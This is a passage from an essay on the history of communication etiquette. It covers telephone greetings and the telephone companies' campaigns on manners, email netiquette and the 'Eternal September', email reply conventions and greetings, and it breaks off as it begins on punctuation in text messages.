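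The two phrases are useful to compare because they had the same author, date and audience, as Erasmus's rules did in Nichols's study. But two phrases are a small sample, and a directory for about 400 subscribers could hardly have determined what people said in the rest of the country. The company had probably written down an existing greeting and added a closing that was not in use.

### Why the person who answers speaks first

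In Edison's plan the caller spoke first, because the word took the place of a bell. Once telephones had bells, the caller no longer needed to shout, and as Mental Floss explains, it made more sense for the person answering to begin. The caller couldn't tell whether anyone had picked up the receiver and was ready to listen until that person spoke. It also helps simply to have a rule about who starts, just as it helps to have one about who calls back when a call is cut off.

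In *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968), Schegloff studied about 500 calls to and from an American police department. He began with the rule that the answerer speaks first, which held in every call except one. In that call, the police rang the American Red Cross, where someone lifted the receiver but said nothing for about a second. The police caller then said "Hello", and the person at the other end gave the organisation's name.

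Schegloff looked for a more general rule that also covered the one call in 500 that had seemed to be an exception. He concluded that the ring is a summons, like a tap on the shoulder or a shout of someone's name, and that the answerer's first word is the reply. If no reply comes, both people notice that it is missing, and the summoner may try again. The police call fits this rule because the caller summoned the Red Cross by ringing, received no reply and summoned it again by saying "Hello".

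The analysis also explains why a caller who has heard "hello" is expected to continue, and usually has to give the reason for the call. The caller is in the same position as someone who calls a friend's name across a room and gets "Yes?" That person cannot walk away, because the friend is waiting to hear what they want.

The answerer's "hello" is therefore more a reply than a greeting, which is why friends can say "hi" to each other right afterwards without seeming to repeat themselves. But "hello" can still be a summons. The police caller used it much as Edison had intended in 1877, and people do the same when they say "Hello?" into a line that has gone quiet.

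The first word also helps the caller recognise who has answered, as Schegloff described in a 1979 study of how Americans recognise each other on the telephone. "Hello" carries almost no information as a word, but even a single "hello" gives the caller a sample of the answerer's voice. A caller who recognises it can say "Hi, Connie", which shows that they know who has answered and gives Connie a sample of their own voice in return. Friends often preferred to be recognised this way instead of giving their names.

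### Countries where people answer with a name

Strangers can't easily recognize each other by voice, and in some countries people customarily gave their names as soon as they answered the telephone. Hanneke Houtkoop-Steenstra (1991) found that Dutch people usually answered with their names, and that callers then usually gave theirs. Anna Lindström (1994) found that Swedish answerers also generally identified themselves. American businesses answered with a name too, but Americans at home mostly said "hello".

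Callers were expected to do more in France than in the United States. Comparing the two countries, Danièle Godard (1977) described French callers who checked that they had the right number, gave their name and apologised for the disturbance before asking for the person they wanted. An American caller could ask for that person immediately without seeming rude.

People who answer with their name let the caller recognize a wrong number straight away, but they also identify themselves to every stranger who calls. Answering with only "hello" avoids this, though the caller may need another turn or two to find out whom they have reached. Neither custom is clearly better, and most calls were between people in the same country. Under those conditions, Young's model predicts that different countries will often settle on different conventions.

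The studies used fairly small collections of recorded calls, so they show what was usual but don't give reliable national percentages. In all these countries the answerer normally spoke first, but what people said differed. We would expect this if the ring determined who spoke first and people followed local precedent for the wording.

### When a screen names the caller

A traditional telephone rang the same way no matter who was calling, and any of several people in a house or office might answer it. A mobile phone usually belongs to one person and shows the caller's name if the number is in the owner's contacts. So when friends call each other on mobiles, both can be fairly sure who is on the line before either speaks.

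In *Mobile phone call openings* (2006), Ilkka Arminen and Minna Leinonen examined how seeing who was calling changed the way people in Finland answered the telephone. People had typically answered landlines with their names. When a mobile showed that a friend was calling, the owner often answered with a greeting such as "moi", Finnish for "hi", and could adapt it to that friend. Arminen and Leinonen call such a ring a personalised summons, because the answerer knows who is calling. Giving one's name remained useful when the caller was unknown.

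Once phone screens showed who was calling, the problem that the old Finnish custom had solved was gone, and friends began to drop the custom in calls to each other within a few years of mobile phones becoming common. The answerer still speaks first, because the caller still cannot see whether anyone is listening.

Ian Hutchby and Simon Barnett (2005) studied mobile calls in Britain and emphasised how much of the landline pattern remained. This may be partly because "hello" can both answer a ring and greet a friend, so English speakers could keep saying it after its purpose had changed. A Finn who answered with a surname had to say something different to greet a friend.

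Caller identification also made it easier to ignore a call. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 19% of American adults said they generally answered their mobile when an unknown number called, 67% said they didn't answer but would check a voicemail, and 14% said they would ignore the voicemail too. In a 2024 survey of 2,000 people in Britain for the price-comparison company Uswitch, a quarter of those aged 18 to 34 said they never answered the phone, and nearly 70% preferred a text to a call. WHYY's *Hello?* (2026), a programme marking the 150th anniversary of Bell's first call, included "Gen Z's telephobia" in its title.

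These figures are self-reported and may overstate how seldom people answer. Pew's question was also about unknown numbers, which many Americans associate with spam, so it is a poor guide to how they treat calls from friends. The surveys don't establish a new rule that people should text before calling, but they do suggest that a ring no longer obliges people to answer as it did when Schegloff studied it. In 1968, a caller who got no answer would normally have assumed that nobody was in, while a caller today may reasonably suspect that the other person looked at the screen and decided not to pick up.

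## Telephone manners taught by the companies, and which lessons held

American telephone companies kept teaching their customers manners for about seventy years after the 1878 New Haven directory. They printed rules in directories, bought newspaper advertisements and trained their operators to be polite. Hagley Library has an etiquette guide that AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, issued around 1950. Unlike etiquette writers such as Erasmus, the companies could also punish people who ignored their rules by taking away their telephones.

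The sociologist Claude Fischer told much of this story in *America Calling* (1992), a history of the telephone up to 1940. According to a review in the Journal of Industrial Teacher Education, his main argument was that consumers ultimately decide which uses of a technology predominate. He relied heavily on industry documents, advertisements and statistics. Such documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but much weaker evidence of what customers did. A company may advertise against a rare bad habit, or keep advertising against one because its earlier advertisements didn't work.

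### Rules for the mouth and the ear

Many early instructions were about the user's body. An 1896 Canadian notice, reprinted by Ingram, told listeners to push the telephone upward against the ear until the lobe filled its hollow and shut out other sounds. Futility Closet's *Brave New World* (2023) quotes a Californian instruction to keep moustaches out of the mouthpiece.

In November 1900 Angus Hibbard, the general manager of the Chicago Telephone Company, wrote an article of advice that is reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post's *Bad Manners on the Line* (2016). He complained that most businessmen kept their faces a foot or more from the telephone, when their lips should have been within an inch of it. He thought the underlying trouble was that they forgot they were talking to a person. By his own account, when a Baltimore capitalist insisted that he couldn't hear a word, Hibbard cured him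 by saying, "Mr. Smith, you lie!", which the man heard perfectly.

The companies did not need to enforce the rule about speaking close to the telephone, because nobody could hear a customer who spoke from too far away. Callers also had a good reason to read out numbers as the company wished, since a mumbled number might connect them to a stranger. *How to Use the Telephone*, part of a 1931 directory for Torrance, California, and nearby towns, asked callers to give 6100 as "Six One (pause) Hundred".

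Under a rule in the same directory, if a call was cut off by accident, both people were to hang up and the original caller was to call again. An interrupted call is a coordination game with two solutions, since either person can call back as long as the other waits. Because every subscriber had the directory at home, each person had a reason to expect the other to follow the rule. It is unknown how many callers did.

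Bell was still teaching schoolchildren to use the telephone in the 1940s, with a booklet described in h2g2's *Effective Telephone Communication for Schoolkids, 1940s* (2017). Many households still had no telephone, so the companies always had beginners to teach, and the continued teaching doesn't mean the earlier lessons had failed.

### The pledge and the campaign against "hello"

AT&T also promoted a "Telephone Pledge". People who took it promised to follow the Golden Rule and to try to be as courteous on the telephone "as if Face to Face". An undated Bell Telephone advertisement made the same comparison and presented courtesy as a way to help operators connect calls promptly. AT&T could not enforce the pledge, and it is unknown how many people took it or what effect it had.

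The winner of a 1910 Bell essay contest objected to starting calls with "Hello", asking whether readers would walk into an office and "blurt out 'Hello! Hello! Who am I talking to?'" The winner wanted callers to begin instead by saying, for example, that Mr. Wood of Curtis and Sons wished to talk with Mr. White. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016) attributes the same question to a "social critic", which makes it seem like independent opinion. Because Bell ran the contest, the essay is better evidence of Bell's preferences than of the public's.

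Not every telephone manager agreed with the winner. Hibbard wrote in 1900 that a person answering a call "properly responds, 'Hello!'" He was annoyed by callers who replied "Who is this?" and started an argument about who should give their name first. He wanted callers to give their own name and ask for the person they wanted. Bell's advertisements of 1916 to 1919, which *Early Telephone Etiquette* lists, also asked people to begin conversations by saying who they were.

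The 1931 directory went further and told people to answer with "Smith and Company, Mr. White speaking" instead of "Hello". By then even Emily Post, a leading authority on etiquette, had accepted "hello". The company's advice became usual in offices, but households mostly kept "hello".

### Operators and the customers who swore at them

The companies had the most control over their own employees. Carmi, in *Taming Noisy Women*, says that the first operators were boys, who had a reputation for rudeness and pranks. Bell hired the first woman, Emma Nutt, in 1878, and by the 1880s operating was women's work. *When Boston Phones*, an undated newspaper comment, says that the companies had taught courtesy to operators long before they advertised it to the public. If operators did become politer, training may not be the only reason, because the companies had also changed whom they hired.

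Operators in turn corrected the public. The conference paper *Disciplining Telephone Users* argues that these corrections, together with advertising and printed instructions, "largely succeeded", and that by the 1920s Americans answered promptly and followed set patterns when they spoke. This directly challenges historians who emphasise how often users ignored the rules. The two views are easier to reconcile if the companies taught people how to make calls but had much less influence over why they made them.

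Hibbard wrote that every large city office had records of men swearing at operators. If a man did it repeatedly, the company investigated and warned him that he must "mend his ways" or lose his telephone. It would then refuse him the use of any telephone where someone recognised him. Futility Closet quotes Fischer as saying that companies also obtained laws under which courts "fined or even jailed profane customers". In *Swearing by Telephone*, an undated item reprinted from The New York Times, a St. Louis physician argued that he had been swearing at the telephone system, not the operators, but he still had to pay a substantial fine.

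The companies did not always carry out the threat. A 1913 newspaper report reproduced by Graber (2023) describes a prominent society woman in Wheeling, West Virginia, who kept abusing operators after they asked her to stop. The company refused to remove her telephone, and the chief operator and her staff went on strike.

Hibbard did not say how many telephones his company removed, or whether warnings usually worked. The rule itself gained official support. A speaker at a hearing of the 90th U.S. Congress (1967–68) said every state had passed laws against abusive calls. But these laws mainly protected people who received them at home, and the hearing was about a federal bill to stop callers the states couldn't reach, so the abuse had evidently continued in another form.

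### The campaign against chatting

The companies failed most clearly when they tried to stop people from chatting on the telephone. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*, Fischer said that for about half a century the companies put notices in directories telling customers to be quick and get off the line.

In 1909 a telephone manager in Seattle listened to a sample of calls from a residential exchange and classed 30% of them as "idle gossip", lasting 7.5 minutes on average. Fischer's *America Calling* gives more of his figures: 20% were orders to shops and other businesses, 20% were calls from subscribers' homes to their own businesses, and 15% were social invitations. The manager disapproved of gossip and may have overcounted it. Even half his figure would mean that many customers were ignoring the notices against gossip.

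These gossip calls took up more line time than their number suggests. If other calls averaged two minutes, gossip accounted for about 62% of the talking time. *When Telephone Operators were Accountants* explains that many companies charged a flat fee for local calls, so the extra minutes brought in no revenue. Growth didn't make calls cheaper to provide, because a larger network needed more operators and more elaborate switching equipment.

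Brevity was also hard to enforce. In The Saturday Evening Post's *What The Operators Overheard in 1907*, an operator recalls women discussing clothes for as long as three-quarters of an hour. Her company had no five-minute limit, and she could not cut them off. Two independent companies, in Indiana and Oregon, asked state regulators to let them charge extra for each call. According to Harry MacMeal's 1934 account, people from all over the countryside came to the Indiana hearing, and many subscribers, presumably among those inconvenienced by long calls, said they did not mind women talking for as long as they liked. The Indiana regulators decided they could do nothing. Oregon's regulators ruled similarly, although they denounced gossip.

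Most of the complaints were about women. *Sharing Domestic Telephony* describes how men treated the telephone as a serious instrument for brief conversations and dismissed women's calls as frivolous. The historian Michèle Martin told Smithsonian magazine that businessmen at first forbade their wives to use the line. Fischer says in the abstract of another paper, reproduced in Moazedi (2020), that women "appropriated" the telephone for social purposes, though companies had marketed it for business and, secondarily, for housework.

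Farm families had particular reason to chat by telephone, since their neighbours might live a mile or more away. In 1920 about 39% of American farms had a telephone, compared with 35% of all households. Many farmers had built lines with their neighbours, so they owned the lines they talked on. Some companies saw the opportunity early. In 1911 a Californian firm advertised its telephone as "a Blessing to the Farmer's Wife" because it relieved the monotony of her life.

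AT&T changed its mind about discouraging social calls in the 1920s. Fischer gives two main reasons. The first is that cars, which people bought largely for pleasure, were selling much faster than telephones. The second is that AT&T's older managers had come from the telegraph business, while their successors came from fields such as marketing and journalism. One of the new leaders told a private conference that discouraging social calls was like a car company telling customers not to drive on Sundays. Arthur Page, an AT&T vice-president and former magazine editor, spoke to the Bell companies' commercial conference in June 1928. The summary of Page (1928), in *Public Relations and Sales*, includes the need to change how households saw the telephone.

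Bell advertised weekly family calls in 1921, and a 1931 sales manual recommended regular calls to friends customers could not visit. The companies had another reason to make the telephone attractive during the Depression, because more than 2.5 million households had cancelled their service by 1933.

Fischer first set out this history in a 1988 article on how the industry "discovered" sociability. In the abstract of the French version, *Gardez le contact! L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité* (1990), he blames the industry's assumption that people would use the telephone as they had used the telegraph. He concludes that consumers alone made the telephone sociable.

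Cost probably mattered more than the abstract suggests. Hibbard, though impatient with wasted time, wrote warmly in 1900 about a mother in Philadelphia and a daughter in Chicago who cried to each other until the charge reached $15. Long-distance calls cost more the longer they lasted, and Bell promoted mainly these calls in 1921 and 1931. But if cost were the whole explanation, Bell should have started selling long-distance conversation to families much sooner. The managers' telegraph background helps explain the delay.

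By the 1930s, some complaints about the telephone came from inside the home. A survey quoted by the Small Home Gazette (2019) found that most people thought the telephone had increased their social contacts. A minority complained of gossip and unwanted calls, and some fathers objected to how much their wives and children chatted.

### Shared lines and telephoned invitations

On a shared line, a neighbour could listen to a call by quietly lifting the receiver, which Americans called "rubbering". Companies disliked it partly because each extra receiver off the hook weakened the signal, but they had great difficulty catching anyone. Polite callers also had to lift the receiver and listen, to check that nobody was talking. The 1931 directory told users of some public telephones to do this before trying to call.

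In 1909 advice reprinted in Graber (2016), Rosanna Schuyler warned speakers against discussing personal affairs on the telephone, since at least one other person could hear everything. She regretted how much country gossip came out this way. She seems to have been more concerned with guarding against listeners than with reforming them. Private lines eventually removed the temptation to listen in, so the end of the habit isn't evidence that anyone had learned better manners.

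Schuyler also thought that long conversations should wait until the afternoon or evening. A woman who talked all morning kept the butcher from taking orders in time to deliver meat for lunch. This was less strict than the rules in the companies' notices, because it let people chat when the line was less busy.

Other writers tried to protect older forms of politeness. In 1901 Annie Randall White called a telephoned dinner invitation "never excusable, save among very intimate friends". In the 1909 Seattle sample, 15% of calls were social invitations, although some were no doubt between intimate friends. Even in etiquette books, the ban lasted little more than twenty years. By the 1920s Emily Post accepted such invitations and explained that custom had removed the disgrace.

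### Which lessons held

| Lesson | Did it suit users? | Could anyone enforce it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak close to the mouthpiece | Yes, so that others could hear them | No need | Held |
| Say "good-bye" at the end | Yes, they already said it | No | Held |
| Answer an office telephone with a name | Yes | Employers could | Held |
| Answer a home telephone with a name | Apparently not | No | Failed |
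| Keep calls short and avoid chatting | No | Only with difficulty | Failed, and the companies reversed it |
| Do not telephone a dinner invitation | No | No | Failed |
| Do not listen to neighbours' calls | Often not | Hardly | Often broken while lines were shared |
| Do not abuse operators | Not when they were angry | Yes, if the company was willing | Rule held, effect on behaviour unknown |
| Be as courteous as you would be face to face | Unknown | No | Unknown |
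| The original caller rings back | Yes | No | Unknown |

One explanation is that instruction works when it suits what users already want, or when the provider can withhold service. The lessons that clearly held suited users, unlike those that clearly failed. Inferring what people wanted only from what they later did would be circular, but there is earlier evidence for two lessons. The Seattle manager recorded people chatting more than ten years before AT&T changed its policy. In Mark Twain's 1880 sketch, a woman says "Good-by" long before Bell's advertisements of 1916 to 1919 asked people to say it, so Bell deserves little credit for that habit. The companies probably taught people more about using the mouthpiece, which was unfamiliar to beginners, although some would have learned by trial and error.

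What users want can also depend on habit. Dutch and Swedish households commonly answered with a name, so people don't always object to giving one at home. By the time of the essay contest, Americans had been saying "hello" for thirty years. The contest might have been more effective in 1880, when few people had formed the habit.

There is much less evidence about withholding service. Abuse of operators is the best test, because angry customers wanted to do what the company forbade and the company could disconnect them. Without figures for abuse before and after the threats, nobody can tell how well the threats worked. Disconnecting a customer also meant losing a subscription, which may be why the Wheeling company would not do it to a prominent customer. Records of how many telephones companies removed, and how those customers behaved after reconnection, would be better evidence than advertisements.

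## Email: written rules, newcomers and software defaults

Email's first rules came mainly from experienced users who wrote down what annoyed them, because no company controlled email as Bell controlled most American telephones. An undated Xerox manual for the mail program Laurel has a section on etiquette, which its author based on "certain gut feelings". It covers rudeness, unsolicited mail and what to do with a message meant for somebody else.

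Shapiro and Anderson wrote a longer guide, *Toward an Ethics and Etiquette for Electronic Mail* (1985), for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Both had used email for over 15 years, and they hoped their guidelines would help customs form faster. They expected tens of thousands of people to take up email in the next decade. By 1995, about one in ten American adults, or nearly 20 million people, had used it, so very few of those who needed the advice can have read it.

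By then the internet had a rulebook for beginners, *Netiquette Guidelines* (Hambridge, 1995), written for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. People usually call it RFC 1855, after its number in the Request for Comments series. It was not a standard, and organisations could adapt it as they liked. Hambridge explained that earlier users had "grown up" with the internet, while the "Newbies" did not know its culture. Route Fifty's *RFC 1855 is a great base netiquette policy for your agency* (1996) recommended it to government offices.

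Like the telephone companies, network administrators could withhold service. Hambridge warned that anyone who sent a chain letter would lose their network privileges, and that advertising in every discussion group would almost certainly get the sender disconnected. She explained the hostility to advertising by saying that the recipient paid about half the cost of delivering an email. But an advertiser who lost one account could open another or forge the sender's address, and unsolicited advertising grew into a large share of all email. Filtering software has since kept far more of it out of people's inboxes than etiquette has.

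### Which written rules lasted

Both guides, like Erasmus's, include some rules that caught on and others that were forgotten. The last column of this table is a rough judgement based on common practice and the design of current mail programs, not a count.

| Rule | Guide | Reason at the time | Practice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not write in capitals | 1995 | They look like shouting | Kept |
| Cut quoted text to what the reader needs | 1995 | Brevity | Mostly abandoned |
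| Keep a signature to four lines | 1995 | Many readers paid by the minute | Widely ignored at work |
| Wait before answering in anger | Both | Hasty replies make quarrels worse | Still taught, effect unknown |
| Label an angry passage as a "flame" | Both | Readers cannot hear tone | Gone |
| Mark a joke with :-) | Both | Readers cannot hear tone | Kept, often as an emoji |
| Label a message that gives away a plot "spoiler" | Both | To avoid spoiling a surprise | Kept, and used far beyond email |
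| Scramble offensive jokes with a simple code | Both | To protect casual readers | Almost gone |

Hambridge warned that "UPPER CASE LOOKS AS IF YOU'RE SHOUTING." Ten years earlier, Shapiro and Anderson had printed a meeting notice with its entire subject line in capitals as an example of a careful, formal message, so they evidently did not read the capitals as shouting. The rule probably lasted because it is very easy to follow and anyone who ignores it is likely to be misunderstood.

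Mental Floss explains the signature rule by saying that each line took up connection time that readers paid for, but that time was usually very short. Four lines of 65 characters would take about a fifth of a second to arrive on a modem running at 14,400 bits per second, a common speed in 1995, and even a 40-line signature would take only about two seconds. The cost was noticeable only for someone who downloaded a hundred messages a day with signatures that long. When per-minute charges ended, that reason no longer applied, and employers began adding logos and legal notices.

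Hambridge also advised people to repeat their address in a signature at the bottom of a message, because some mail programs removed it from the top. Programs now display the address reliably, but people still sign emails with their contact details, much as they would hand over a business card.

Rot13, the code for offensive jokes, replaced each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "uryyb". Nobody could read the joke by accident, and applying the code again restored the original. Many discussion sites now serve the same purpose with less effort by hiding text until the reader clicks on it. No equivalent replaced the "flame" label, which required angry writers to admit they were angry, though those calm enough to do so might not have needed the label.

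The advice to wait before sending an angry reply has changed very little. Shapiro and Anderson told people to write the reply, file it and reconsider it after 24 hours, and Hambridge told them to wait overnight. Newer guides also repeat other parts of the old ones. Walla Walla University's *E-mail Etiquette Guidelines*, in its 2021–22 handbook, compares an email to a postcard, as Hambridge did, and warns against sarcasm. Penn State's *E-Mail Etiquette* suggests considering a telephone call or a meeting instead, as Shapiro and Anderson did. Such guides show only that teachers still think the advice is needed.

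### Were people angrier by email?

Shapiro and Anderson thought email might differ from other media most in its tendency to provoke emotion. Casual and formal messages looked alike on a screen, jokes misfired without a tone of voice, and the reply command made it easy to answer immediately, whereas a letter might lie on a desk for days. Users called an emotional outburst a "flame", and at first they often applied the word to their own.

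Early experiments supported the idea that typing made people less restrained. In 1984 the psychologists Sara Kiesler, Jane Siegel and Timothy McGuire reported on experiments in which groups of three students tried to agree on the answer to a problem, either face to face or by computer. The students who typed made more hostile remarks, including insults and swearing. Lee Sproull and Kiesler then studied email in a large American company. In 1986 they argued that email removed the cues that remind people of their audience and of each other's status, and that people pay less attention to norms without these cues.

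Martin Lea and colleagues challenged this account in 1992. They pointed out that hostile remarks were a small proportion of messages even in the studies cited as evidence of flaming, and that some researchers had defined flaming broadly enough to include other uninhibited talk. They also argued that flaming depended on the group. People who study or complain about email may have remembered heated messages better than the many dull ones around them.

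Another objection comes from a 1998 analysis of 60 studies, in which Tom Postmes and Russell Spears found little support for the idea that people who can't see each other stop following norms. People in anonymous groups tended to conform more closely to whatever was normal in that setting. In 2000, Postmes, Spears and Lea reported on students who used email during a course. Each group developed its own style of message and followed it more closely over time, but members wrote differently to staff. Hostility in one newsgroup could therefore be a local norm that newcomers learned there, rather than a general effect of the medium. Shapiro and Anderson's own observations fit this explanation better than the missing-cues account, because they saw no significant difference in flaming between strangers and people who knew each other.

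The email guides' warning about sarcasm has stronger support. In an experiment that Justin Kruger and colleagues published in 2005, people sent one another sarcastic and serious statements and expected recipients to tell which was which about 78% of the time. Recipients who heard the statements were right about 73% of the time, and those who read them in an email about 56%. Guessing would have given 50%. The senders presumably "heard" their own tone as they typed, which would explain why each generation of guides has had to repeat the warning.

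### The September that never ended

Usenet, a system of public discussion groups, began in 1980, and most of its early users were at universities or technology companies. Every September, new students got accounts and began posting without knowing the groups' etiquette. These beginners "could be assimilated within a few months", according to an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, quoted in *The September that never ended*.

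In 1993 commercial services began bringing members of the public onto Usenet all year round. By January 1994 users were complaining about customers of one such service, Delphi, and Dave Fischer wrote that September 1993 would go down in history as "the September that never ended". The Jargon File attributes this to America Online, and Vice repeats that America Online opened Usenet to its customers in September 1993. Boing Boing (2015) also gives the year as 1993. Flow's *Do we misremember Eternal September?* (2023) corrects the date to March 1994, two months after Fischer used the phrase, so America Online's service can't have inspired it.

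A decline in manners is harder to establish. Most of the testimony comes from people who were there before the newcomers, and Flow cites the critic Ernie Smith's view that the story is really about gatekeeping. Boing Boing quotes Fischer himself calling his memories of a more enlightened Usenet "mostly heavy rose-tinting and confirmation bias". He said he had been an arrogant geek in his early twenties.

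### How much growth a rule can survive

Old users could have felt overwhelmed even if none of them behaved any worse. Suppose 100,000 users all trim the text they quote, then a million newcomers join and 30% of them learn the rule. The number who follow it rises from 100,000 to 400,000, but they are now only 36% of the 1.1 million users. For half of all users to follow the rule, 45% of the newcomers would have to learn it. If trimming and not trimming were equally good conventions, someone who wanted to match other people would do better not to trim when only 36% of users did.

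The arrival of new university students each September weakened the rule much less. If 10,000 students join 100,000 users who all follow the rule, and 30% of the students learn it in their first weeks, about 94% of users then follow it. The other students have nearly a year to learn it or leave before the next group arrives.

With a constant inflow, the result depends on two rates. Let g be the monthly growth in the number of users and l the share of users ignorant of the rule who learn it each month. If nobody leaves or forgets, the share who do not know the rule settles at

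u = g/(g + l)

Route Fifty wrote in March 1996 that half the people on the internet had joined within the past year. The number of users had therefore doubled, growing by about 6% a month. Suppose newcomers arrive without knowing a rule. If 30% of the users who don't know it learn it each month, about 17% of all users won't know it at any given time. If only 5% learn it each month, about 55% won't. Most users can therefore know a rule even during very rapid growth, provided newcomers learn it quickly.

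The formula underestimates the ignorant share because newcomers learn partly by watching others, so they learn more slowly when fewer users follow the rule. If l = m(1 − u), where m is how fast newcomers would learn if everyone around them followed the rule, the ignorant share settles at g/m, as long as g is smaller than m. With 6% growth and m at 30%, it is 20%. But if m is 5%, newcomers arrive faster than the group can teach them, and the share of users who follow the rule shrinks toward zero.

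The constant September eventually ended, at least in the United States. By August 2003, only 7% of American internet users had been online for about a year or less, which corresponds to growth of roughly 0.6% a month. Even a rule with an m of 5% could survive that growth, but only if enough people still followed it in 2003 for newcomers to notice.

Some communities have absorbed very large inflows of newcomers. For *Surviving an “Eternal September”* (2016), Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill interviewed participants in NoSleep, a horror-fiction community on the discussion site Reddit with an unusual convention of commenting on every story as if it were true. The interviews suggest that NoSleep survived a sudden and sustained surge of new members without major trouble. Kiene and colleagues credited its active, well-organised moderators, members who corrected one another, and software that limited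 the damage from rule-breaking.

People who had left in disgust would have been harder to interview, but a later study by Lin and colleagues used Reddit's records to examine several communities that had grown enormously. According to *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an “Eternal September”*, a blog post that Hill co-wrote, these communities appear to have kept their identities through strong moderation and voting. By contrast, most Usenet groups had no moderators, and readers could not hide bad messages by voting them down.

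### Old members stop learning

Newcomers also bring new habits, which long-standing members may not adopt. Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues examined this in *No Country for Old Members* (2013), using years of posts from two beer-review websites. On one site, early reviewers introduced a beer's smell with the word "aroma", but later reviewers increasingly wrote "S", for "smell".

For each month, the researchers built a statistical model of the whole community's language and measured how surprising each member's posts were under it. The measure, called cross-entropy, is

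H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ q(wᵢ)

Here n is the number of words in the post and q(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the i-th word. H would be 3 if every word had a probability of 1/8, and 5 if every word had a probability of 1/32. A higher H means that the writer's language was further from the community's.

At first, members readily took up new terms and their language moved closer to the community's. Then their language stopped changing while the community's continued to change. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker* puts the turning point typically a third of the way through a person's membership, however long it lasted, so someone who stayed for six years would stop adapting after about two. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) also reports that the turning point depended on how long the member would eventually stay.

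A community's conventions can therefore change even when few members change their habits, because the people who follow the older convention gradually leave. That convention can last as long as those people stay, even after newcomers have stopped learning it.

The pattern may not apply to people who belong to many groups. *All Who Wander* (2015) used the same kind of measure on users active in several communities and found that they did not drift away from each community's language. When the comparison included common content words, they kept moving closer to it. Users who were about to leave matched the community's language better than those who stayed. Most email users write to colleagues, relatives, shops and schools, so they are more like these users than like devoted beer reviewers. Someone who learned email in 1994 may therefore no longer write as they did then.

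### Where the reply goes

A person replying to an email can write above or below the original text. On Usenet, careful users quoted a sentence or two, marked each quoted line with a symbol such as ">", and wrote their answer underneath. A message that raised three questions could get three short answers, each below its question. Hambridge told people to summarise the original at the top or include "just enough text of the original to give a context", because Usenet messages travelled between computers by different routes and a reply could reach a reader before the message it answered.

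Quoting the original above the reply was less necessary in email between two people, because the recipient had written the original and probably remembered it. Mail programs also made it easier to put the reply first. Microsoft Outlook, which many offices adopted in the late 1990s, copied the entire original into the reply and put the cursor above it. Users who simply started typing therefore replied at the top, and also broke the rule about trimming quoted text. Gmail, which Google launched in 2004, does the same but hides the older text behind a small button.

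Replying above the quoted text is now normal in ordinary email. The default very likely helped, since newcomers in the 1990s who had never heard of the Usenet rule (700,000 people in the million-newcomer example) would have followed the program's layout without choosing it. Once they were the majority, anyone who replied at the bottom risked a colleague seeing only the quoted text and assuming the reply was blank. Long exchanges are also hard to follow when they mix the two orders, so people had a reason to match whoever had written before them.

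The default may not be the only reason people began replying above the quoted text, however. Office workers also liked this order because they saw the latest message first, and anyone who joined the discussion late had a complete record underneath. Software designers may have chosen the default because it suited these customers. Comparing similar users of programs with different defaults would give the strongest evidence of the default's effect. Mozilla's Thunderbird, for example, long placed the cursor below the quoted text unless the user changed the setting.

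The older practice of replying below quoted text survives where a community still teaches and enforces it. Linux developers, who discuss much of their work by email, tell contributors to trim quoted text and answer beneath each relevant passage. They often comment on code line by line, so an answer at the top would leave readers searching for the line it refers to.

Another default determines who receives a reply. Shapiro and Anderson noted that many mail systems in 1985 sent each reply to everyone who had received the original, unless the user prevented it. In their example, a message goes to 20 people, and each replies to all. If every recipient then comments on every reply, each inbox receives 1 + 20 + 400 = 421 messages. They asked people to list fewer recipients, and Hambridge later told users to "watch cc's when replying". Most current programs have separate commands for replying to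 the sender and replying to all, so polite users no longer have to remember to override the program, though people still reply to all unnecessarily.

### Greetings and closings from letters

A letter begins with "Dear" and ends with a phrase such as "Yours sincerely". People writing email could have dropped both, because the program shows the names of the sender and recipient, and office memos had neither. Several studies of professional email among native English speakers found that greetings and closings were often missing.

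Joan Waldvogel's *Greetings and Closings in Workplace Email* (2007) compared several hundred messages from two New Zealand workplaces. One was an educational organisation where restructuring had left staff with low morale and little trust in management. The other was a manufacturing plant where staff and managers got on well. Greetings and closings were much more common at the plant. Status and how well people knew each other also made some difference, but Waldvogel concluded that workplace culture mattered more.

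Comparing two workplaces can't establish what caused the difference, since they also did different kinds of work. But the finding is what we would expect if each office had settled on its own convention. An email with no greeting may seem efficient in one office and cold in another, which is a reason to distrust guides that prescribe one greeting for everyone.

*Openings and Closings in Workplace Emails* (Rygg, 2021) examined 927 Norwegian messages to see how individuals open and close emails when the genre has no fixed formula. In Swedish and Danish emails, closings vary much more than openings. An opening only has to address the recipient, while a closing can thank them, repeat a request or wish them a good weekend, so writers have more reason to vary it.

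Emails therefore still have a place for a greeting and a sign-off, as letters did, but the rules about what goes there are looser. "Hi" can now open a message to a stranger, which few writers of business letters would have accepted. Two people may also start with full greetings and drop them after several quick replies, when the messages begin to resemble a conversation.

Software has started to supply this wording too. In 2016 Google engineers reported that Smart Reply, which suggests short ready-made answers, accounted for about 10% of replies in one of the company's mobile email apps. Chatbots can now draft the whole message, usually with a greeting and closing that a writer who wants neither has to delete. This could make formal openings more common, but there is little solid evidence yet.

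The closest evidence comes from experiments on text chat. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that people who used suggested replies wrote more positively, and that their partners felt closer to them and found them more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using suggestions judged that partner more harshly. A warm greeting in an email may similarly count for less if the reader thinks a program wrote it. The participants were strangers, though, and colleagues who email every day can judge each other's goodwill from much more than a greeting.

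## Texting: how old marks gained new meanings and old limits left traces

Each text message appears in its own bubble, so the reader can see where it ends without a final full stop. Many people therefore leave it out. American college students were doing so early on. In a 2007 study cited in AWP's *Punctuation Can Influence Meaning of Text Messages, Recent Study Finds*, they ended sentences in texts and instant messages with punctuation only 39% of the time.

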